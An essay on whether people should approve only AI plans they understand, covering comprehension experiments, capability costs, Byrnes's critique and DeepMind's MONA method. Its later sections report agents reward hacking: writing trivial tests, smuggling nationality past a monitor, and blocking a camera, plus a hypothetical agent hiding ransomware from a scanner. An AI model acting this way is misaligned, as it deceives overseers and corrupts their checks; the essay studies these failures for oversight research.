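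But the experiment sets a lower standard than the requirement. The chemistry was invented, so there was no reason behind the rule for students to learn, and they could score well just by following it. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 78 students studied short programs that defined family relations. When the program defined a grandfather, 46 of them gave the relation a wrong name, yet they still averaged 5.15 out of 7 on questions about who had that relation to whom. Similarly, a clinic manager could apply "schools first" correctly in every town without knowing its purpose.

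Explanations can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), people learned a disguised version of noughts and crosses, so that they could not rely on practice. Two groups of 29 chose moves before and after training, and one group also saw explanations of a strategy that a machine had learned. On positions where a player could win in two moves, the group with explanations did better after training than the other group. When a win took only one move, the explanations made no difference, and when it took three, people did worse after reading them than before. The researchers conclude that an explanation helps only if it is simple enough to absorb and saves more effort than it requires. The groups were small, and earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. Still, a department that tested its reviewers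 only after they read the planner's explanation could not tell whether the explanation had confused them.

In these experiments, people wrote or adjusted the explanations by hand. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) had language models write them. The training was meant to teach people to find a fault quickly by choosing the test that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. Of 144 participants, 40 learned from feedback alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short ones by experts. They then solved 15 problems about electrical circuits, water pipes and searching a list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started out strongest, the experts' short explanations helped with circuits, but the language models' explanations did not.

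Three language models had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-made templates from earlier experiments, though two of the models had written some of the explanations themselves. Those models date from early 2025, and current ones may teach better, but a high rating from an AI judge did not mean that people learned anything. The department therefore has to test its reviewers as well as the explanation.

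### Checking rules for a robot

None of these experiments asked people to approve a plan. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) came close by testing a common belief among engineers that people can check a robot's behaviour if they can read its formal specification. A formal specification states in logic what a system must and must not do, and when. *STL* found 25 papers that claimed such specifications were easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

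In one experiment, 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, each looked at 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with a specification of what the blue robots had to do. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win the game for blue. If not, they had to say whether no plan could obey it or some obedient plans would lose. They earned more money for more correct answers.

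On average, participants judged the specifications correctly 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were sound, so a participant who called every one sound would have scored about 50%. Participants preferred specifications in plain English to formulas or decision trees, but plain English did not measurably improve their accuracy. People who knew formal methods did better on average, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

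Participants mostly erred towards approval. They usually judged sound specifications correctly but missed the problem in most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to rule out every losing one. The participants were new to the task and had little practice in looking for failures, so trained reviewers might do better. But a department that tested its reviewers only on good plans would miss this bias.

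### A test for the vaccine plan

Suppose the department wants to know whether its reviewers understand the decision to start with schoolchildren. Epidemiologists who had no part in the plan write 20 questions. Each question describes one change and asks whether starting with schoolchildren would then lead to more or fewer hospital admissions than starting with the over-65s. For example, the schools might close for most of November, or the main strain might mostly infect older people. The correct answer is "more" for ten questions and "fewer" for ten, so a reviewer who defends the plan by always answering "fewer" gets only half right. Reviewers work alone and may not consult the planner. They may keep the plan in front of them, since the test isn't meant to measure memory.

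The pass mark is 15. A reviewer who guesses every answer passes with probability

(C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2%

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to get exactly *k* of the 20 questions right. The table gives the chance of passing for reviewers who know more, if their answers to different questions are independent.

| Chance of getting each question right | Chance of passing |
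|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 65% | 25% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% |

The test excludes guessers well, but it will also fail one in five reviewers who would get 80% of such questions right on average. If the department allows retakes with new questions, a guesser who makes five attempts has a 10% chance of passing at least once. In Baer and colleagues' study, which also had 20 two-way questions, the average participant with correct explanations would have fallen just short of the pass mark.

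Few epidemiologists would need to guess, because they already know a lot about influenza. If general knowledge gives them a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, a quarter of them will pass without having understood anything specific to the plan. The department should first try the questions on similar experts who have not read the planner's explanation, and replace any that most of these experts answer correctly. This also provides the comparison between people with and without the machine's explanation that Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires.

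A pass mark of 15 also allows five mistakes, and a single misconception could cause all of them. A reviewer who does not realise that the plan depends on the vaccine stopping transmission might answer every other question correctly and pass. The department should identify the few conditions the plan needs to succeed, and require a correct answer and a correct written reason for each. It should also show reviewers several versions of the plan, some with a serious flaw added by the examiners, and ask which would work and why. This checks for the bias towards approval that Siu and colleagues found.

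The examiners also need to know the right answers. Muggleton and colleagues could mark their students because they had invented the chemistry, but nobody has a complete answer key for influenza. If the examiners take the answers from the planner's own simulation, the test will measure only whether reviewers agree with the planner. They could instead use records of past winters and a model built by other researchers, and drop any question on which the two disagree. This limits the test to matters people already know something about, but a superhuman planner might be most useful outside them. Nobody could write an answer key for the January reserve, so it would fail before any reviewer took the test.

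If developers reward the planner when reviewers pass, it can also learn to teach them the likely answers instead of the reasons behind the plan. To prevent this, examiners can write the questions after the planner has submitted its final explanation, and keep them secret. But people tend to ask similar questions about similar plans, so this protection would weaken over time. Developers could also never train the planner on reviewers' test scores, although they would then lose a direct way to improve its explanations.

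The hardest failure to test for is one that nobody has imagined. The examiners learn about the plan largely from the planner's explanation, so if the explanation leaves out a danger, they may never ask about it. They can find some of these dangers by changing randomly chosen quantities in the simulation, including ones that look irrelevant. But if the simulation omits a danger, such as nurses who work in schools being unavailable for care homes, no random change will reveal it. Asking reviewers to come up with their own ways for the plan to fail may help, especially if they know the clinics at first hand.

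Such a test takes a lot of expert time. If two specialists each spend an hour writing a question and settling its answer, 20 questions take 40 hours, not counting the time needed to try them out and mark written reasons. The questions also work for only one plan. A health department could do this for a vaccination strategy it chooses once a year, but not for every weekly schedule change. It would have to save the full test for decisions that could do serious harm, and check the rest with a few questions or a short teach-back.

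## Why would the requirement cost capability, and when is the cost worth paying?

A comprehension requirement takes up reviewers' time, but it can cost much more through the plans it blocks. The capability cost measures that loss. Let *V* be the true value of a plan, *A* the set of all plans the planner can find, and *U* the plans in *A* that the reviewers understand. Then

capability cost = (highest *V* in *A*) − (highest *V* in *U*)

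The capability cost cannot be negative, because every plan in *U* is also in *A*. It depends only on the best plan in each set, so a rule that blocks 99 of 100 plans has no capability cost if the remaining plan is the best one. In the vaccine example, if the staff can understand the care-home plan but not the schools plan, the capability cost is 100 hospital admissions. A better planner adds plans to *A*, and the cost grows when reviewers can't follow the best new ones.

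### Why measured performance can mislead

Nobody can observe *V* before acting, so a planner ranks its plans by a score, such as the number of admissions in a simulation. Comparing scores with and without the requirement can therefore give a misleading estimate of its cost. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a score can mislead, using three outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the outputs rate 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the least acceptable output ranks first.

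Suppose an AI scores three plans, and reviewers understand all but the one with the highest score. Requiring a plan they understand means choosing one that scores 0.02 lower. If that plan's true value is 0.9 and the top-scoring plan's is only 0.4, the requirement improves the outcome. It also loses no capability, because the reviewers already understood the best plan. *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, reports a similar result on a coding task, where an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward than one trained with the paper's method but did worse on tests it had not seen.

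Not every flawed score has this effect. A score that overrates every plan by the same amount still ranks them correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. In the familiar pattern, which Gao and colleagues studied in 2023, harder optimisation first improves true quality and then reduces it, but other errors can produce steady improvement or immediate decline. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates the outcome to how often extreme values occur. If excellent plans are more common than huge scoring errors, a plan with a very high score is usually excellent, and searching harder helps. If huge errors are more common, the high score is usually the result of one. In the worst case, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines formally, raising the score threshold lowers the average true value of the plans above it.

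A restriction can therefore improve results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this for agents with a misspecified objective. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers specify the objective with an astronomical amount of information, but a sufficiently limited agent can still do better than the status quo. The theorem is about limits on capability in general, so a comprehension requirement would have this benefit only if plans that exploit errors in the score are harder to understand than good ones, or if people reject such plans once they understand them. An engineer who worked out why a water plan scored well might discover that it maintains pressure only where there are sensors. But if the error comes from an assumption the engineers share, they could understand the plan and still approve it.

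### Move 37

The standard example of a good action whose reasons experts could not see comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, which players normally use to press an opponent's stones towards the edge of the board. But AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, where it seemed to give Lee territory (Go Magic, *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*).

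Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move at 1 in 10,000. According to DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

If AlphaGo had needed the commentators' approval, it would have had to play a different move, which would have lowered its chance of winning. Accounts of the match disagree about how much the move mattered. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) describes it as apparently the turning point. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says it did not win the game, because an expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, though it was a blow to him personally. The move seems to have been sound. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game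 2)* (2019), the later Go program KataGo would also have played it, after exchanging one pair of moves.

Some of AlphaGo's strange moves, such as Move 37, were brilliant, but others were bad. The British Go Association reports that in the fourth game, which Lee won, AlphaGo played several strange moves near the end that lost points.

Move 37 shows that good opaque actions exist, but it is weak evidence of how much a comprehension requirement would reduce performance elsewhere. A slight advantage can decide a game of Go, whereas a water plan that is slightly worse than the best still supplies nearly all the water. Losing at Go also harms nobody, so DeepMind could let AlphaGo play any move and see what happened.

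### Byrnes's argument that the tax could be enormous

Steven Byrnes thinks restrictions of this kind could remove nearly all of an AI's capability. His *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, first published in 2023, examines a form of process-based supervision that he learned about from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The AI thinks in a sealed environment and then proposes a step, such as sending an email. People audit some of these proposals before anyone carries them out, and training rewards the AI only for how good the step looks to the auditor, regardless of what happens afterwards. Byrnes considers the method's alignment tax, meaning how much more powerful an AI could be if its developers ignored the method. He thinks this tax would be very large, and possibly infinite, in the sense that the supervised AI couldn't accomplish anything significant.

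The requirement reduces capability partly because the auditor lacks context. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a lot about metallurgy and the design so far. To learn this, the auditor might have to redo much of the project. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if the auditor had run it alone.

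Steps meant to gather information are even harder to judge. His example is an AI trying to make a cheaper LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The AI says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. The auditor cannot see whether the AI is really unsure. They can only ask whether they would be unsure themselves, but the AI may have worked out things they have not, or vice versa. So training favours questions that look useful to the auditor over questions the AI needs answered.

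The rest of the capability loss comes from reasons that people cannot follow at all, and Byrnes gives Move 37 as an example. He thinks long audits with AI assistance would reduce this part of the loss but not eliminate it.

The comprehension requirement is milder than process supervision, the method Byrnes criticises, because it restricts which plans people may carry out but leaves developers free to choose how they train the planner. In Byrnes's set-up, only the auditor's judgement separates the useful email from a million similar ones during training, so the auditor has to be able to pick it out. If developers instead train the planner on how well its aircraft fly, the planner learns to pick out good options itself, and the engineer only has to follow its explanation of why the tempering temperature matters. Byrnes says that doing a project while keeping every step legible to a boss is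 "annoying but probably doable". However, training on results also rewards a planner for gaming those results and for persuading its reviewers, so developers can avoid much of the loss of capability only by accepting a risk that process supervision was supposed to remove.

The LiDAR purchase also looks easier under the comprehension requirement. A reviewer can understand why a laser project needs the safety standard without knowing what the AI already knows, and an unnecessary purchase would waste only $225. The objection is stronger when a planner proposes a two-year experiment, because whether the planner needs the result then matters a great deal.

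Byrnes assumes that future AI systems will learn a model of the world, choose actions by planning with it, and learn from rewards which situations are good, roughly as a human brain does during a lifetime. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models, and that the tax might have been zero or even negative for the AI systems that existed when he wrote. He also worries that his complaints have good answers he did not try hard enough to find. His argument is a thought experiment without measurements, but other researchers have measured how much accuracy language models lose when trained to give answers that people can check.

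### Can explanation remove the cost?

One reply is that the planner can move some plans into *U* by explaining them. Farquhar and colleagues say they are knowingly giving up incomprehensible plans that happen to be very good, but they expect an AI under their method to be able to propose new strategies and explain why they would work. Even Move 37 made some sense to one expert without any explanation from AlphaGo. According to Cade Metz's report for *Wired* (2016), Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, was puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move connected with the 18 black stones AlphaGo had already played.

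But Fan Hui had lost five games to AlphaGo and then spent months advising the team that built it, so he was unusually well prepared. A reviewer can also see what a move is for without being able to say when it would be a mistake. Fan Hui saw the move's purpose in ten seconds, which suggests that some opaque plans have short explanations that experienced reviewers can find or learn. But this isn't evidence about plans like the January vaccine reserve, which may have no short explanation.

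Another reply is that many tasks have several good solutions, so reviewers will probably understand one of them. Suppose reviewers have a 10% chance of understanding any given plan that is nearly as good as the best. If there are 20 such plans, and the chance of understanding each is independent of the others, reviewers have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of understanding at least one. The calculation fails if all 20 plans rely on the same trick. A city can lay out its water mains in many ways that work about equally well, but if every excellent plan needs the half-empty reservoir, having 20 of them does not help. The reply is therefore stronger for tasks with many different routes to a good result than for tasks where every good plan depends on a single discovery.

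### Do human organisations already pay this tax?

Companies routinely restrict talented people to projects their managers can follow. This may waste much of what the most capable employees could do, but companies accept the loss and keep operating.

Byrnes thinks the comparison with employees misdescribes process-based supervision. To match an AI trained that way, an employee would have to believe, before sending each email, that the world was about to end and that the boss would then send them to heaven or hell based on how sensible the email looked. Real employees, even lazy ones, care at least a little about what happens when someone reads the email. This is a good objection when an AI is trained only on how its steps look. It doesn't apply to a planner trained on results whose plans are then reviewed, which is closer to the position of an ordinary employee.

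The comparison is also weak because managers usually share most of their employees' background, so a good employee's reasons are rarely far beyond them. People also often choose to give up the requirement rather than lose capability. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of investors who delegate to financial advisers and patients who delegate to doctors, although the advisers charge unwelcome fees and the doctors spend less time on each case than patients would like. The investors and patients expect the extra competence to outweigh these differences in priorities. People in organisations can live with a comprehension requirement for some decisions, but hardly any organisations apply one to everything.

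### The break-even calculation

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on what happens when an opaque plan fails. Suppose an understood plan is worth 100. An opaque plan is worth 130 if it works and −1,000 if it fails, and it fails with probability *p*. Its expected value is

130(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 130 − 1,130*p*

The opaque plan's expected value, 130 − 1,130*p*, is less than the understood plan's value of 100 if the probability of failure, *p*, is greater than 30/1,130, or about 2.7%. Above that threshold, the requirement is worth imposing. If a failure loses only 100 instead of 1,000, the expected value is 130 − 230*p*, and the threshold rises to 30/230, or about 13%. In general, if the understood plan is worth *a* and the opaque one is worth *b* when it works and *f* when it fails, the break-even probability is (*b* − *a*)/(*b* − *f*).

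| Value if the opaque plan fails | Break-even if success is worth 130 | Break-even if success is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| −100 | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| −1,000 | 2.7% | 8.3% |
| −10,000 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

If staff notice a failure early and go back to the understood plan, the outcome might still have a value of 50. Reversibility matters because it limits how bad *f* can get. An opaque plan that people can undo may be worth trying even if it fails a third of the time. If the plan could do ten thousand units of damage, it has to work more than 99.7% of the time to justify a gain of 30.

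### Why the rule should depend on the stakes

Because the break-even point varies so much, a single rule for all decisions will be too strict for some or too lax for others. An agency might make 100 decisions a year. In 90 of them a failed plan is still worth 50, and in the other 10 a failure is a disaster. Opaque plans fail 5% of the time, and the other values are as before, with success worth 130. The table shows the expected annual total under three rules.

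| Rule | Disaster worth −1,000 | Disaster worth −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No comprehension requirement | 12,075 | 7,575 |
| Requirement for all 100 decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Requirement only for the 10 serious decisions | 12,340 | 12,340 |

Requiring comprehension for every decision is much better than never requiring it if the disaster is the larger one, but worse if it is the smaller one, because the agency gives up a small gain on 90 minor decisions. The graded rule does best in both cases, so the agency can adopt it without knowing exactly how bad a disaster would be.

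Herrmann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument. They model a person who is unsure what an AI believes and values, and prove that the person should hand over every possible decision only if the AI is almost perfectly aligned. This means the person would agree with the AI's preferences among actions after learning exactly what it believed and valued. But delegating particular kinds of decision can make sense even when the AI is considerably misaligned, if its better judgement or wider range of options brings a large enough gain. The proof assumes that both the person and the AI maximise expected utility, which real people and AI systems rarely do. It also does not address comprehension, but it supports deciding case by case how much to trust a planner.

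Their model complicates grading decisions by their stakes, because an AI with more options than the person it replaces faces different decisions and may get into high-stakes negotiations that the person would never have entered. An agency should therefore grade a plan by what it could lead to, even if the original question was minor. The agency also has to watch for large plans that arrive as a series of small ones, since a hundred steps that are each easy to reverse can together produce a change that is not.

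### How uncertain the inputs are

The understood plan's value of 100 is probably the easiest number to estimate, but it is also uncertain. If that plan has a 1% chance of a −1,000 failure, its expected value falls to 89, and the break-even failure rate for the opaque plan rises from 2.7% to 3.6%. The comparison therefore depends on how much more often opaque plans fail than understood ones. Review also costs money, and if it uses up 10 of the 100, that alone raises the break-even rate to 3.5%.

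The value of 130 for the opaque plan usually comes from the planner's own score. A planner that searches many plans for the highest score will tend to pick one whose score is too high. If the true value is 110, the gain is only 10, and the break-even drops to 0.9%. The score may also miss benefits, or a superhuman plan may really be worth 200, which would raise the break-even to 8.3%.

The cost of failure is harder to estimate, because people can't easily list the ways a plan might fail if they don't know why it should work. Suppose the agency expects each failure to cost 1,000, but one in ten costs 10,000. The average failure then costs 1,900, and the break-even falls to about 1.5%.

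The chance of failure is the hardest input to estimate. If a planner's plans were independent and similar to one another, 22 successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate was below 13%. It would take 112 to show that the rate was below 2.7%, and about a thousand to show that it was below 0.3%. Fifty successes without a failure would rule out only rates above about 6%. That record could justify opaque plans for minor decisions but not for serious ones, which are also the decisions an agency makes least often. If the planner behaves differently when more is at stake, success on minor decisions is no evidence about serious ones.

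People can be more confident about the stakes of a plan if they control its limits. The water engineers can't follow the planner's hourly valve schedule, but they could install mechanical stops that keep the pressure within a safe range, and return to the old settings within an hour if residents complained. They would need to know the worst the valves could do, but not why the schedule works. The half-empty reservoir has no such safeguard, because if a dry summer follows, nobody can refill it until the rain returns. A graded rule would therefore let the engineers try the valve schedule while keeping the reservoir full.

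## Can an AI be trained to use only strategies its overseer understands?

The comprehension requirement removes opaque plans after a planner has produced them. A developer could instead try to train the planner so that it never learns to rely on strategies people can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a training method with this aim, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in January 2025. Most research on overseeing advanced AI tries to expand the range of strategies that human experts can understand, whereas MONA is meant to remove the agent's incentive to go outside that range.

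### Two training objectives

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions, receives rewards, and learns to repeat the behaviour that earned the most. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains it to choose the action at step *t* that maximises the expected value of

*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at that step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent therefore learns to give up some reward now if this leads to more later. That makes long-range planning possible, but it also lets the agent learn a reward hack that takes several steps, in which an early action looks harmless and prepares a later one.

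MONA trains the agent to maximise only

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ

where *a*ₜ is the overseer's approval. The overseer is the person or system that rates actions during training, and the approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because the sum contains no later rewards. The approval is not, because the overseer thinks about the future. An agent can still learn actions that pay off much later, as long as the overseer can see in advance why they should.

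Suppose a water planner decides where to put a city's pressure sensors and then sets the valves. An overseer rates the sensor placement by how useful it looks, and a computer scores the valve settings by the share of sensors that show enough pressure. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Where the sensors go | Overseer's rating | Valve score afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the whole network | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
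| Near the pumping stations | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

With *γ* at 1, ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the planner to put the sensors near the pumps, where the pressure is always high. Under MONA, the valve score has no effect on the placement, and the planner learns to spread the sensors out because the overseer rates that at 0.9 and putting them near the pumps at 0.7. The overseer doesn't have to realise that sensors near the pumps would make the valve score meaningless. But if the overseer had rated the placement near the pumps at 0.95, perhaps because those sensors are cheap to maintain, MONA would have taught the planner to choose it.

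Rewarding individual steps, as process supervision does, does not by itself limit an agent to strategies its overseer understands. If training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns steps that look good and also set up a high final score. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues therefore compared agents that received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions.

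### The incentive theorem

The method rests on a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. Farquhar and colleagues find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from each action to whatever it affects. The agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to a reward that counts in its training. This includes every later state and reward for an ordinary agent, but only the state, reward and approval at the current step for a MONA agent.

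One example is an agent that is trained to make money and discovers that it can email ransomware to people. If the developers penalise it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the agent no reason to learn this, because a compressed file looks no more useful to the overseer than an uncompressed one. This holds even if the overseer has never thought about compression.

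The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. The theorem also does not cover behaviour that the agent acquires without training rewarding it.

Two further proofs concern performance. If the approval equals the value of acting optimally from then on, MONA produces an optimal agent. If it equals the value that a human expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better, because it can choose a better action at each step than the expert would have chosen. But both proofs measure performance by the specified reward and assume that the approval is exactly right, which a person's forecast rarely is.

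### Writing tests and then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, which they designed so that an agent could cheat over several steps. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a programming problem, wrote ten tests, and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The model earned more reward when its code passed more tests. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it much.

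After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. A small penalty for long code probably made the cheating more extreme, since the cheat was shorter. Because of cheats like this, the ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agent also tried easy tests during training, but it didn't learn to prefer them, because its reward for writing a test didn't increase if its code later passed.

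### Loan decisions without nationality

In the second task, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor, again a copy of the model, read the summary and deducted reward if it mentioned or alluded to the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the applications. Whether income exceeded expenses indicated the correct answer 70% of the time, and nationality indicated it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

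0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent's score was nearly perfect, although the monitor hardly ever found anything to penalise. To see where the extra reward came from, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same answer as correct. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The ordinary agent had passed on the applicant's nationality in its summaries, despite the monitor.

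An agent could score above 0.4 on this data only by using nationality, so all the reward that MONA lost was illegitimate. The gap between the two scores is therefore not evidence of a large loss of capability.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still passed the information on without mentioning nationality. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid the subject before this training, so the concealment probably wasn't a response to the penalty.

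No person acted as overseer in the programming or loan task, and both tasks had only two steps. The ratings were also much narrower than a forecast of usefulness, since one covered the correctness of tests and the other mentions of nationality. The results show that an agent doesn't learn a two-step cheat if later rewards cannot influence its first step, but not that people would understand everything a MONA agent learned. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a task in which agents bid against each other in auctions, but it was inconclusive because the ordinary agents never colluded consistently.

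### The camera and the length of the horizon

For longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so the agent can earn nearly twice as much by first blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. They based the approval on how valuable each action would be to an agent that did the task properly, then added random errors to imitate an imperfect overseer.

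The researchers could also vary the optimisation horizon, which is the number of steps whose rewards count when the agent learns an action. The horizon is one step in MONA and the whole game in ordinary reinforcement learning. At intermediate horizons, training adds up the rewards for the next few steps and uses the overseer's approval for everything beyond them.

With accurate approval and a horizon of one, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. As the horizon grew, agents cheated more often by blocking the camera. When the approval contained large errors, agents with a short horizon often failed to finish the task, and a longer horizon helped. Even then, some horizons let the agent do well without cheating. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the researchers could lengthen the horizon further before cheating appeared. A safe horizon therefore depends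 on how many steps the cheat takes, and developers wouldn't know that number for a cheat they hadn't discovered.

Looking further ahead usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the path that looks better over two steps turns out badly on the third.

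MONA might have worked only because the agent never discovered the trick with the camera. To test this, the researchers started one set of runs with an agent that always used the trick. Under MONA, the agent stopped using it after about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the task.

### Why the overseer must not wait for the results

An overseer who finds it hard to forecast might prefer to see what happens before giving a rating. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. They had a separate copy of the model, which they did not train further, make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to reveal the applicant's nationality in its summaries, because this led to more decisions that counted as correct and therefore to higher approval. The later reward was again influencing the first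 step, even though the optimisation was still myopic.

The researchers rank ways of giving approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. This resembles requiring reviewers to be able to repair a plan, and the researchers consider it too conservative because people can often judge a plan they could not carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the task in the real world and bases approval on the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

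The overseer could also ask a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders might notice that a loan summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the agent for a cheat that only the traders had noticed. A water company would face the same problem if it had a reliable forecast that a half-empty reservoir prevents shortages but didn't know why. Better forecasts improve the agent's performance, but unless the overseer also understands the reasons for them, MONA doesn't keep the agent to strategies the overseer understands.

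Approving every step also takes a lot of work. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful annotation, and every component developers add to a reward gives the agent something new to exploit. MONA still requires this work, but it removes the incentive to exploit a faulty rating over several steps.

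### What MONA does not prevent

A MONA agent can still cheat within a single step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. A chatbot can also flatter its user in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make steps small enough that an overseer can judge each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable damage, but nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

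MONA does not prevent a harmful scheme that fits within a single step, which is a serious limitation for the comprehension requirement. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a planner that writes a four-hundred-page water plan and then submits it has taken one step. MONA would reward the planner for making that document look good. Developers could make the planner submit the plan in sections and have an overseer rate each one, but somebody would still have to judge how the sections work together, and a rating of the whole plan would again cover one very large step. People would therefore still need to review the finished plan, even if MONA made the planner less likely to have learned to prepare a deception over many separate submissions.

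In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah warn that MONA offers no guarantees even against cheats that take many steps. The actions that look best to people at each step might happen to lead to such a cheat. An agent might also acquire goals that differ from its reward, work out a long plan, and take a single action that commits it to following that plan later. The training does not reward this, but teaching an agent to reason well could cause it as a side effect. They do not think this will necessarily happen, but they consider it a reasonable concern.

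### How much performance it costs

Farquhar and colleagues say that Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. In a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, how the method gets around this. Shah replied that to some extent "you don't get around it". A brilliant idea and a clever reward hack can look the same to an overseer, so a method that stops reward hacks also loses some brilliant ideas.

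Shah thinks the agent's explanations could recover much of the loss, since the overseer would only have to check them. But according to the paper, letting the agent explain itself before the rating can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

Overseers will sometimes be wrong. A reader of the post worried that a MONA agent would learn to impress its judges without getting anything done. In reply, Shah described an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on the menu, but would then see the mistake and approve of going back. The agent might be inefficient, but not useless. This is a good answer for websites, where mistakes show up immediately and do little harm, but if an overseer wrongly approves of draining a reservoir, the mistake might not show for years.

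Shah has speculated that MONA could even improve the performance of current models, though it would require much more human input. When an agent receives one reward after hundreds of actions, the reward doesn't show which actions earned it, whereas an overseer can rate the tests as excellent but not the code. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks this approach could make AI systems far less capable, and Shah has confirmed that MONA is the idea Byrnes criticised.

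The experiments cannot settle this disagreement. To measure how much capability the restriction takes away, researchers would need a task with an excellent strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. None of the three tasks had one, because in every case people already understood the behaviour the researchers wanted.

### Whether developers should use it yet

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time. They advised developers to improve their monitoring first, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. Training an agent against a weak monitor favours whatever misbehaviour the monitor misses.

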